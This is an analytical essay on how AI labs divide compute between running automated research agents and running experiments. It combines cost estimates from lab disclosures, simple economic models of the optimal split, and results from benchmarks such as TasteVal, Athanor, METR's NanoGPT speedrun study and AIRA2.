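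Total spending can't be calculated from a median, because the people in the top tenth could each have spent $7,000 a day or $70,000 without changing either of the August figures. The two figures do set a minimum for the average. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths spend at least $600, the average must be at least $940, even if everyone else spends nothing. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits incomes, the average is about $3,800.

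OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its data cover most but not all of their agent use. If the spending and the running time refer to the same use, an average of at least $940 for 24.8 agent-hours is at least $38 per agent-hour. That is 40 times the 95 cents in the first example, so an estimate based only on written tokens at 2024 prices would be far too low for these agents.

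The number of H100s that a day's spending would keep running is

S × (1 − g) / (24 × r)

S is the spending at API prices, g is the provider's margin as a fraction of the price, and r is the hourly rent of an H100. If we assume that r is $2 and g is zero, $600 a day pays for 12.5 H100s running continuously, and $7,000 a day pays for about 146.

Actual rents have been higher in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which surveys buyers and sellers of computing capacity, found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a market median of about $3.39 an hour without such a contract, though Narahari writes for a company that rents out GPUs. The contract price is probably closer to what a lab pays, since labs reserve most of their chips for years at a time.

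The margin is less certain, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it costs to run its researchers' inference. The lower rows of the table assume that the margin is half the API price.

| Rent per H100-hour | Margin | $600 a day | $2,400 a day | $7,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | None | 12.5 | 50 | 146 |
| $2.35 | None | 10.6 | 43 | 124 |
| $2.35 | Half | 5.3 | 21 | 62 |
| $3.39 | Half | 3.7 | 15 | 43 |

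Under all four sets of assumptions, the median researcher in August used a handful of H100s and someone at the 90th percentile used dozens or more. But the conversion can mislead when rents change quickly. The increase from $1.70 to $2.35 would reduce the estimated number of chips by 28%, even if the agents used the same hardware. API prices also fall over time, as much because of competition as because of chips.

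The cost per agent-hour matters even more for Anthropic, because the company has disclosed how many agents it has but not how much it spends on them. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour and the cost of an agent includes no margin. At 95 cents an hour each, 30,000 agents would use about 12,000 H100s, or 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. At $22 an hour, they would use about 281,000, or 24%. Both percentages would be lower in August, because Anthropic had added capacity by then, and a margin would reduce them further. The range is too wide to tell from the number of agents alone whether they are competing seriously with experiments.

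### What researchers spend on experiments

Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments and 1,000 for automating research. As a check, he divides the 1,000 H100s among an assumed 1,000 employees and gets about 16 minutes of text generation per person per day. The same headcount would mean ten H100s per employee for experiments and one for AI assistance. On the assumptions in the table, the median researcher's agents alone used four to twelve H100s by August 2026.

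Experiment compute has grown too, and Dean defines it narrowly. He counts most of OpenAI's development work in 2024 as training or synthetic data generation, so a broader definition of experiments would give each person far more than ten H100s. OpenAI's R&D budget is a better comparison for 2026. If R&D again receives half of the roughly $50 billion committed to compute, that is about $68 million a day, or $68,000 a day for each of 1,000 people.

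Dean's headcount is an assumption about 2024, and OpenAI's research organisation may now be much larger. With 3,000 people, the R&D budget would be about $23,000 per person per day. The researchers' inference then takes up the following share of it:

| Average inference per researcher per day | With 1,000 researchers | With 3,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $940 (minimum for August) | 1% | 4% |
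| $3,800 (lognormal estimate for August) | 6% | 17% |

If half the API price is margin, these shares would halve, while monitoring would raise them by a fifth. So in August, inference for automated researchers probably used far less compute than the rest of OpenAI's R&D, though it may already have used enough to displace some experiments.

The shares in the table may have been higher by October. The median had quadrupled since August, and if everyone's use had grown at the same rate, the shares would have quadrupled too, to between 5% and 67%. The top of that range is hard to believe, because it combines a large headcount with heavy spending by a few people and no margin. But 20% would be quite possible, and that is too large for a lab to ignore. The estimate also assumes that prices stayed the same. If researchers had moved to a more expensive model, their spending could have risen much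 faster than their use of chips.

The cost of agents can also be compared with the cost of a researcher's experiments. A researcher with 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour uses about $35 million of experiment compute a year. That is generous but not absurd for a leading lab. On the budget above, OpenAI would have $25 million of R&D compute a year per person with 1,000 researchers, or $8 million with 3,000. At API prices and August's rate of use, the median researcher's agents cost about $219,000 a year, less than 1% of the cost of the 2,000 GPUs. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, agents cost about $2.6 million a year, or about 7%.

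The 50 Claude 3.5 agents, at $414,000 a year, would also cost little more than 1% as much as the GPUs. If the researcher spent equal amounts on agents and experiments, each agent would have only about $8,000 a year for experiments. At the 2026 contract price, that would rent about half an H100 for the 18 hours a day that the agent spends waiting. A lab could add many more agents before their inference took a noticeable share of its chips, but it would soon run out of experiments for them to work on.

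That advantage shrinks quickly as agents become more expensive to run. Fifty agents at $38 an hour, the minimum that OpenAI's August figures imply, would cost nearly $17 million a year at API prices. If half of that were margin, the agents would still use about a quarter as much compute as the researcher's 2,000 GPUs provide.

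## Choosing the split between researchers and experiments

Whether a lab has too many agents or too few depends on how much progress one more chip-hour would add if spent on agents or on experiments, so even an exact count of the chips running agents isn't enough to decide. If a chip-hour of agent work would advance the research more than a chip-hour of experiments, the lab should move chips from experiments to agents until one more chip-hour adds as much progress in either use.

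The average value of an hour of agent work can be a misleading guide to how much compute agents should get. Even if agents come up with every idea a lab tests, one more agent adds very little when the lab already has hundreds of good ideas and no free chips to test them on.

A lab can also spend too much on experiments and too little on planning them. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 four simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs at their original speed, and asked it which of nine optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, a lab should adopt. Eight of the nine can be ruled out within half an hour because they can't meet the criteria, but the agent trained them all to the end. It reached the right answer after 19 hours, when a careful schedule would have taken four. The run used about $2 of tokens and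 about $520 of GPU time, so a little more planning would have helped far more than another GPU.

Pakhomov and colleagues then built a program that makes the agent write a plan first and stops jobs once early results make them unnecessary. With four of the five models they tried, a run costs less than $15 in tokens and frees up to 57 GPU-hours, worth about $390 at the same cloud prices. But extra tokens help only if the agent uses them well, and asking it to finish faster did not fix the problem. The savings would be smaller in ordinary research, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents reliably waste time.

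### Deriving the rule

Let C be the compute a lab has for research in some period, K the part that runs researchers and E the part that runs experiments, all in chip-hours:

C = K + E

Progress, R, depends on both K and E. Because the budget is fixed, each chip-hour added to K comes out of E. The move raises progress by ∂R/∂K, the gain from one more hour of researcher inference, and lowers it by ∂R/∂E, the gain from one more hour of experiments. Progress is highest where the two are equal:

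∂R/∂K = ∂R/∂E

This holds if both uses have diminishing returns. They probably do, because a lab gives its first chips to the most promising experiments and its first agents to the most useful work. If the lab orders separate chips for inference and training, it should compare gains per dollar instead of per chip-hour.

### Fixed proportions

The simplest assumption about R is that every experiment needs a set amount of agent work. Suppose an experiment runs for 100 chip-hours, and the agents that plan it, write its code and analyse its results use another 5. Progress is then the number of experiments the lab completes:

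R = min(K / 5, E / 100)

Each experiment takes 105 chip-hours, 5 for the researchers and 100 to run, so the best share for researchers is 5/105, or 4.8%. With 1.05 million chip-hours split this way, the lab completes 10,000 experiments. Adding an hour to only one side would not increase that number, and moving an hour from one side to the other would reduce it.

A lab loses many more experiments by running too few agents than by running too many. Doubling the researchers' share to 9.5% still lets the lab complete 9,500 experiments, but halving it to 2.4% lets the agents prepare only 5,000 and leaves half the lab's chips idle. A lab that is unsure how much agent work its experiments need should therefore err on the side of too many agents.

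Some research projects have recorded their actual split between researchers and experiments. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, turned a small, raw language model into a useful assistant in 104 hours. The agents' inference cost $1,074 at list prices and the GPU time cost about $10,800, so the AI researchers accounted for 9% of the total cost. If half the list price is margin, their share was about 5%.

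*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that used about 2,400 GPU-hours and, by a rough estimate, tens of millions of tokens. At $5 per million tokens and $2.35 per GPU-hour, fifty million tokens would cost $250, or about 4% of the combined cost of tokens and GPU time.

The projects used these shares, but a different split might have worked better. Athanor's agents also ran on a frontier model while improving a model with only 4 billion weights. A lab that tested its ideas on larger models would spend more on experiments for the same amount of agent work, so the researchers' share would be lower.

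### A power function

Fixed proportions leave no room for one input to replace the other. In practice, an agent that thinks for longer may choose better experiments, and a lab with plenty of chips can test two ideas instead of working out which is better. A power function allows for this:

R = K<sup>0.2</sup> × E<sup>0.6</sup>

Doubling the researchers' compute raises progress by 15%, and doubling the experiments' compute raises it by 52%. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more compute for researchers adds about 0.2% to progress. One more chip-hour adds 0.2 × R/K if it goes to researchers and 0.6 × R/E if it goes to experiments. Setting the two equal gives

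K / E = 0.2 / 0.6

so the best split is 25% for researchers and 75% for experiments. The size of the budget doesn't affect it.

The exponents are made up for the example, but their sum is plausible. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would move about five times faster with ten times the compute. That implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute as a whole, compared with 0.8 here. The guess doesn't indicate how to divide the 0.7 between researchers and experiments.

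| Researchers' share | Progress, compared with the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 62% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 15% | 97% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 40% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 64% |

An even split gives researchers twice their optimal share of compute but reduces progress by only about 10%. Doubling K multiplies progress by 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.15, and cutting E by a third multiplies it by (2/3)<sup>0.6</sup>, or 0.78, so the gain from K offsets much of the loss from E.

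Progress changes little near the best split because an extra chip-hour there adds as much when given to researchers as to experiments. As more chip-hours move from one to the other, each adds a little less in its new use and takes a little more from the old one, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Missing the best split by five percentage points reduces progress by about half a percent, and missing it by ten reduces it by about 2%.

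Dean's projection for 2027 gives AI researchers 6% of a lab's compute and experiments 35%, so researchers would have 15% of what the two use together. If this power function were correct, raising their share to 25% would increase progress by only 3%. The loss from a poor split becomes serious near the ends of the table, where a lab has hardly any AI researchers or hardly any experiments.

### What a lab's spending can reveal

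An outsider who knew the exponents could work out the best split. Cunningham and colleagues work backward from a lab's spending to estimate how much each input matters.

In the model, human researchers, researcher inference and experiment compute together produce research effort. This effort improves algorithms, which leads to more capable AI models that then contribute to the research. Treating inference compute and experiment compute as separate inputs allows either to become a bottleneck. If experiment compute is scarce, the AI models may produce good ideas that the lab can't test. If inference compute is scarce, the lab may have an excellent automated researcher but be unable to run enough copies of it. People can also be the bottleneck if agents still do some parts of the research badly.

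Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to a formula for how the inputs combine, because that depends on poorly understood differences between people and AI systems. They assume instead that a lab buys its research effort as cheaply as possible. Such a lab spends on each input until a further dollar adds the same effort everywhere. For an input X with price p, this means that

p = μ × ∂R/∂X

where R is now research effort and μ is the same number for every input. Multiplying both sides by X puts the lab's spending on the input on the left. On the right, X × ∂R/∂X is the input's elasticity multiplied by R. Since μ and R are the same for all inputs, a lab's spending on each input is proportional to its elasticity:

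spending on K / spending on E = elasticity of K / elasticity of E

A lab with the power function above would spend three times as much on experiments as on researcher inference. An outsider could infer from this that the elasticity of experiments was three times that of researcher inference, but not whether the exponents were 0.2 and 0.6 or 0.1 and 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues settle this by measuring effort on a scale where doubling every input doubles effort, which makes each elasticity equal to the input's share of spending.

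*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to R&D in general. Labour accounts for about 70% of R&D spending in data from the US National Science Foundation, so the paper uses 0.7 as the elasticity of research effort to cognitive labour.

### Whether labs spend optimally

This assumes that labs spend their money well. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a lab may not, in which case its spending reflects what its managers believe each input adds. They know far more than outsiders do, but their spending is still weak evidence about the elasticities.

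Suppose doubling a lab's research staff would raise its output by 50%, while doubling its GPUs would raise output by 18%. The elasticities would be about 0.58 and 0.24, so the lab should spend roughly two and a half times as much on staff as on GPUs. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training models. Either those guesses about output are badly wrong, or labs can't reach the ideal mix, perhaps because they can't hire good researchers fast enough.

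Labs' budgets have also changed too quickly for the method to work well. If the exponents were constant, the best share for researchers would stay the same. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share for coding inference suggests that agents became much more useful within six months or that the share was far too low at the start. Either way, an average over the year would not measure a stable elasticity.

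Unknown internal prices matter less for the split between agents and experiments. If both run on the same chips, an hour costs the lab the same in either use, so an outsider needs only the chip-hours. A company that values its agents' inference at API prices and its experiments at cost will overstate the agents' share. For example, if agents use 10% of the chip-hours and half the API price is margin, they will appear to take 18% of the spending. Comparing either use with spending on staff still requires the true cost of a chip-hour.

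Even a well-run lab could be some way from the best split, because progress changes little near the optimum. In the power-function example, the lab would lose less than 4% of its progress if researchers had anywhere from 15% to 40% of the compute, and managers would hardly notice the loss. An outsider who saw researchers getting 40% and assumed this was optimal would conclude that researcher inference matters two-thirds as much as experiments, when the correct figure is one-third.

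In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming. Estimates of how well labour can replace experiment compute are also inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that labour and compute are strong substitutes in one model but strong complements in another, which accounts for experiments growing along with frontier models.

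### What the two-input model leaves out

Besides K and E, research still needs people to choose goals and check on the agents. In the ten-week architecture project, the agent did the research, but a person spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during active phases. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous projects would need 13 to 25 people working full time. Once a lab runs out of people to do this, it can't usefully start more projects, and it may do better to put spare chips into larger experiments within existing ones.

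*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Running more agents then adds less and less until better models take over more of the human tasks. The paper considers only AI labour and does not address how a lab should divide compute among all the uses it has in research, which it leaves to future work.

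Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Within an hour of starting, all four Athanor agents had built their training data mainly from the same public collection, which supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The few alternatives they tried later scored lower, and the agents dropped them. None of their experiments compared two data sources with everything else held constant. Zhou and colleagues consider this lack of variety the clearest limit on the agents' research.

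Duplication lowers the return to researcher inference. If the number of distinct ideas grew only with the square root of the number of copies, the exponent on K in the power function would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the best share for researchers would fall from 25% to 14%. The loss may be smaller, because copies can also build on each other's work. After the first 21 hours, every new best model in the Athanor project combined the training of several agents. A lab could also reduce duplication by assigning its agents different approaches or using more than one model.

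The simple model also treats experiment compute as the same whether the lab uses it all at once or over several weeks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that extra time lets researchers run more rounds of experiments, using the results of each to plan the next, whereas extra chips only let them try more things per round. In Athanor, a reinforcement learning job typically took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. An agent that needed each result before it could plan the next job would get through about 50 rounds in 104 hours. More GPUs would let it test more variants in each round, but it would get more rounds only if the jobs ran faster.

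When a lab has few rounds of experiments, it has good reason to have agents think harder about what to test in each one. The Athanor agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs, so they could have done some extra thinking without delaying anything, though it would still have used compute.

*AIRA_2* (2026) works out a related choice, between N, the number of parallel workers, and t, the time each one runs, with a budget of C = N × t. It assumes that performance rises with log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1), where γ and β measure how much time and extra workers help. The best choice is

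N = √(γC / β) and t = √(βC / γ)

With four times the budget, the lab should double both the number of workers and the running time. Putting all the extra compute into more workers would leave them too little time to learn from their results.

### The case for a small share

One informal estimate is that a lab with capable automated researchers will probably use at least five times as much compute for experiments as for running the researchers. The researchers would then use at most about 17% of the combined compute, and much less if they don't need long reasoning.

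A single instruction from an agent can start a job that occupies many chips for hours. Ideas that improve small models often fail on large ones, so labs repeat promising experiments closer to the size of the final model. Each repeat multiplies the experiment compute but adds little agent work.

The argument depends heavily on the size of the experiments. If an agent costs $22 an hour with no profit margin, and an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, three hours of agent work uses about 28 H100-hours. That is 4% of the total compute if the work leads to a 640-chip-hour experiment, like the comparison of data mixtures described at the start, but 74% if it leads to a ten-hour test on one chip. The five-to-one estimate holds when the average experiment uses at least five times as much compute as the agents that prepare and analyse it, and when more agent work would do little to reduce the number of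 experiments.

For the power function, the second condition can be stated exactly. Giving experiments five times as much compute as researchers is optimal when 1% more researcher inference would let the lab reach the same result with 0.2% less experiment compute. If it would save less, researchers should get an even smaller share.

### The case for a large share

Agents could do much more work for each experiment. A lab might let them reason for hours before they propose anything, or have 20 agents develop rival proposals and criticise one another's, then test only the best. In the fixed-proportions example, 20 times as much agent work would raise the agents' compute from 5 to 100 chip-hours per experiment, and their share of the total from 4.8% to 50%. Deciding which ideas to pursue also uses tokens. *PrimeScientist* (2026), a system that directs an agent's effort towards promising lines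 of research, uses part of its inference budget to reflect on earlier attempts, which leaves less for new ones if the budget is fixed.

With that much thinking, each experiment would take 200 chip-hours in total instead of 105, so the lab could run only about half as many. The extra thinking would be worthwhile only if the lab learned at least 1.9 times as much from the average experiment as before. An improvement that large may be possible, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts with less than half as much experiment compute, although they compared a model with people rather than long thinking with short.

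Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* similarly argues that a developer should spend roughly equal amounts of compute on training a model and serving it, because spending more on one can save on the other. Under the power function, an even split between researchers and experiments is optimal when 1% more researcher inference saves 1% of experiment compute. Saving that much would require agents to predict many results well enough that the lab could skip the experiments.

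*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports a larger share for researchers with a thought experiment about a lab that has the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects that lab to make much less progress should also expect a lab with a huge number of very fast automated researchers to make much more. One objection is that labs have adapted their methods to the number of researchers they have. A lab that suddenly lost most of its staff would do badly at first but might recover as it automated more of its work, and one that suddenly gained thousands of agents might need time to find good uses for them. Another objection is that the thought experiment adds labour without reducing the compute for experiments, whereas real agents take some of that compute away.

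Both cases could be right about different work in the same lab. Suppose 10% of a lab's research compute goes to projects with small tests, where agents use 74% of the compute, and the other 90% goes to projects with large experiments, where agents use 4%. Agents would then use about 11% of the lab's research compute, even though they used most of the compute on the projects with small tests.

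## Measuring whether more thinking can replace experiments

Longer thinking by agents saves compute only if the thinking uses less compute than the experiments it replaces. Researchers can test this by giving agents the same problem and the same chip, varying how much they think, and comparing how many chip-hours each needs to reach a given result. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published the most direct test so far. Their benchmark, TasteVal, measures what they call experimental research taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

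### How TasteVal works

TasteVal consists of eight newly built AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or modelling human preferences. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and can't run code. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so being a good programmer doesn't help a Researcher.

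A run ends after 40 hours of H100 use or 120 hours of elapsed time. The 40 hours include only time when the chip is working. They leave out the compute used to generate the Researcher's own tokens, which a lab would have to weigh against the compute for experiments. The median run by a model lasted 48 hours, so the chip was probably idle for several hours. A lab that had reserved the chip would pay for those hours too.

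Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts were paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours, then directed the same Coder within the same limits as the models. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's score is the average of six runs per task, so the benchmark compares a typical run by a model with an unusually good one by a person.

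The compute multiplier compares how long the model and the expert take to reach the final score of whichever did worse. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with a lower score after 40 hours, and the expert reached that score in 10, its multiplier is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, which means it could match a 40-hour expert result in about 17 hours. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because there are only eight tasks and multipliers can differ by orders of magnitude between them. The next two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

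Final results have improved much more slowly. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 was only 14% ahead of the experts, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. A better researcher can therefore save a lab a lot of compute in reaching a result that people could also reach, but going well beyond that result is harder.

### What happened when Opus 5.0 thought for longer

Jaffe and Sherburn varied the amount of thinking by running Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum effort. They also built a variant called Super-Think, in which the Researcher must keep generating tokens during an experiment until it reaches 200,000 or the experiment finishes.

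| Setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Experiments proposed per run | Cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 25.1 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 22.9 | 3.40 |

The multiplier rose with the number of tokens across all four settings. If Super-Think filled its quota in each of its roughly 23 experiments, it generated about 4.6 million tokens per run.

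Judging by the last two rows, Super-Think seems to have been 64% more efficient than maximum effort. A direct comparison on six tasks found a 38% gain, but the interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The difference between low and maximum effort is larger, but their intervals still overlap.

The transcripts give some idea of how the thinking helped. Super-Think often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment finished and listed the results that would make it stop the run early. It also searched the literature more widely. It proposed about as many experiments as the model did at maximum effort but cancelled nearly three times as many, so at least part of the saving probably came from ending poor experiments sooner.

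An agent that could predict results accurately could skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models do this on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. They gave models the description of each experiment and the earlier results from the same run, then asked them to predict the experiment's score. They divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the run. Always predicting the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation in training prevents an error below about 0.21. Models have closed half of this gap, reaching an error of about 0.41. Predictions this accurate may be good enough to rank very different ideas, but they can't replace a test of a small improvement. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

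Only more experiments can settle some questions, such as whether a small improvement is due to luck. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress.

Judging research proposals isolates thinking even further, because the model sees no new results. *TASTE*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic, which built it, estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's 92 answers 77% of the time. More thinking improved the judgement of Fable 5 but not of the other models. However, the benchmark only measures agreement with researchers, who can prefer a proposal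 that would fail.

### When extra thinking pays for itself

Suppose a result takes the baseline researcher B chip-hours of experiments. A researcher with a multiplier of m<sub>1</sub> needs B/m<sub>1</sub>, so raising the multiplier to m<sub>2</sub> saves

B / m<sub>1</sub> − B / m<sub>2</sub>

chip-hours. The extra thinking is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

The costs in TasteVal give a rough estimate of how much each run spent on agents. Jaffe and Sherburn price an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so the full 40 hours cost $100. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip and all the agents. Super-Think cost 42% more, or about $400. That was 53% more than Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, which therefore cost about $262. Subtracting the chip leaves about $162 for the agents at maximum effort and $300 with Super-Think.

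The extra $138 is close to an estimate based on the token quota. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, 4.6 million tokens cost $115. The increase in output was less than 4.6 million tokens because Opus 5.0 already wrote some at maximum effort, but Super-Think probably also read more tokens, which would add to the cost.

At maximum effort, Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 1.29, so it needs 31 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result. A 38% gain would raise the multiplier to 1.78 and cut the time to 22.5 hours, saving 8.5 chip-hours worth $21. If the agents spend money at a steady rate, they would cost $126 for 31 hours at maximum effort and $169 for 22.5 hours with Super-Think. The lab would therefore spend $43 more on thinking to save $21 on experiments.

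If half the API price is margin, a lab running its own model would pay about $21 for the extra thinking and roughly break even. Engineering could matter just as much. In preliminary tests, a small change that made better use of cached text cut the Researcher's token bill about fivefold without affecting its performance. A chip shortage alone would not make the extra thinking more worthwhile, because the agents need chips too.

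The result is very different for larger experiments. The table assumes the agents do the same amount of thinking and gain the same 38%, whatever the size of the experiments.

| Expert's experiment compute | Chip-hours saved | Value of the saving | Cost of extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 H100-hours | 8.5 | $21 | $43 |
| 80 H100-hours | 17 | $43 | $43 |
| 4,000 H100-hours | 854 | $2,135 | $43 |

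At API prices, Super-Think breaks even if the experiments are twice as large. If they are 100 times as large, it saves about 50 times what it costs, and would still break even if it raised the multiplier by only 1.4%. But if those larger experiments also require 100 times as much thinking, for example because agents have far more logs to read, the lab again pays twice what it saves.

The saving also shrinks as researchers improve. On a 40-hour task, raising the multiplier from 0.58 to 0.97 saves 28 chip-hours, but raising it from 0.97 to 1.29 saves only ten. Even a researcher who needed no experiments would save only 31 chip-hours compared with Opus 5.0 at maximum effort. A lab with very good researchers would therefore gain more by giving them larger problems than by making them think longer about the same ones.

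### Comparing agents and people at the same cost

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared models and people on TasteVal by total cost, counting tokens, GPU time and the experts' pay. The average expert run cost $9,123, about 30 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5. On the four tasks they report separately, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people at lower cost.

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such comparisons called the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that amount and people are better value above it, because agents tend to make quick progress at first and then slow down. Opus 5.5 had no clear horizon on those four TasteVal tasks, because people did not catch up with it within the budgets tested.

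METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, those 16 hours cost roughly $2,500.

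Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. Each had 32 H100s and could spend up to a combined $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had an expenditure horizon of zero, because their apparent improvements vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%.

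These horizons are sensitive to the cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a 1% speedup cost people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, or about $280 for each of their 25 combined records. They spent an average of 24 hours, worth $3,600, on each of the six records they discussed in detail. If those six were typical, experiments made up only about 7% of the cost of a human record.

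The study didn't vary the balance between tokens and experiments, so we can't tell from it which balance would have been best. The agents always had 32 GPUs available, so they had little reason to limit their experiments, and METR considers its setup inefficient. But METR expects a more efficient setup to lower the cost without doing much to raise the largest speedup the agents could find. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to a few settings, and more thinking would have helped only if it had led to better ideas.

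Opus 4.8 looks much stronger on TasteVal, where its multiplier of 0.84 is close to the experts'. The NanoGPT record already included two years of improvements, some of them by AI, whereas the TasteVal tasks were new to everyone. In a lab, agents might likewise do well on a new problem and badly on a training method that engineers have refined for years.

### More GPUs, more time or a better model

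A lab that wants better results from its agents can add GPUs, let the agents run longer or use a better model. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 30 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Each GPU had its own agent, and the agents could build on one another's solutions. The table gives the average percentile on the human leaderboards for agents using Gemini 3.0 Pro.

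| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Going from one GPU to four helped a lot, but going from four to eight made little difference after the first few hours. With the same total compute, eight GPUs for three hours did slightly better than one GPU for 24 hours, and their lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. This lead depended on sharing results. Eight agents that started afresh each time reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly better than one agent on one GPU.

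Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted their scaling formula from the previous section to these results. For a budget of 192 GPU-hours, the fitted values give an optimum of about ten GPUs for 19 hours, close to the eight GPUs for 24 hours that they used. The formula can't separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of more experiments, because each additional GPU comes with another agent and its tokens.

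Switching to a better model saved far more experiment compute than Super-Think did. On eight GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71.7 after three hours, while Gemini 3.0 Pro needed 24 hours to reach 71.8. The newer model got nearly the same result with an eighth of the GPU time, although training it also took compute.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested something closer to longer thinking. In one version, the model wrote each solution in a single attempt. In the full system, it could reason in several steps, run small tests and fix its mistakes before submitting. The full system was 5.5 points ahead after three hours but only 2.3 after 72. This fits the idea that careful work can partly replace experiments, since the full system's advantage was greatest when the agents had only had time for a few experiments. The small tests also used GPU time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect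 of thinking.

Reliable measurement mattered more than additional thinking or experiments. When agents scored their own work, their results stopped improving after 24 hours, at about the 57th percentile. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the agents reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and kept improving. Agents that trust a lucky score can spend days developing the wrong idea, even if they reason about it carefully.

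### Studies that report both bills

Only a few studies give costs for both tokens and GPUs, and agents' share of the total varies enormously between them.

| Study | GPUs per agent or run | Agents' share of the combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn, Opus 5.5 | 1 | About 65% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, Opus 4.8 doing both jobs | 1 | About 50% |
| METR, most runs | 32 | 10–30% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 | 9% |
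| Pakhomov and colleagues, the wasteful run | 4 | Under 1% |

The second row comes from a version of TasteVal in which one agent both designs the experiments and writes the code. Its tokens cost $101 per run, compared with $190 when Opus 4.8 directed a separate Coder, and its multiplier was about the same (0.80 instead of 0.84). Jaffe and Sherburn needed the separate Coder for a clean measurement, but it nearly doubled the agents' cost, and a lab would have no reason to copy that setup.

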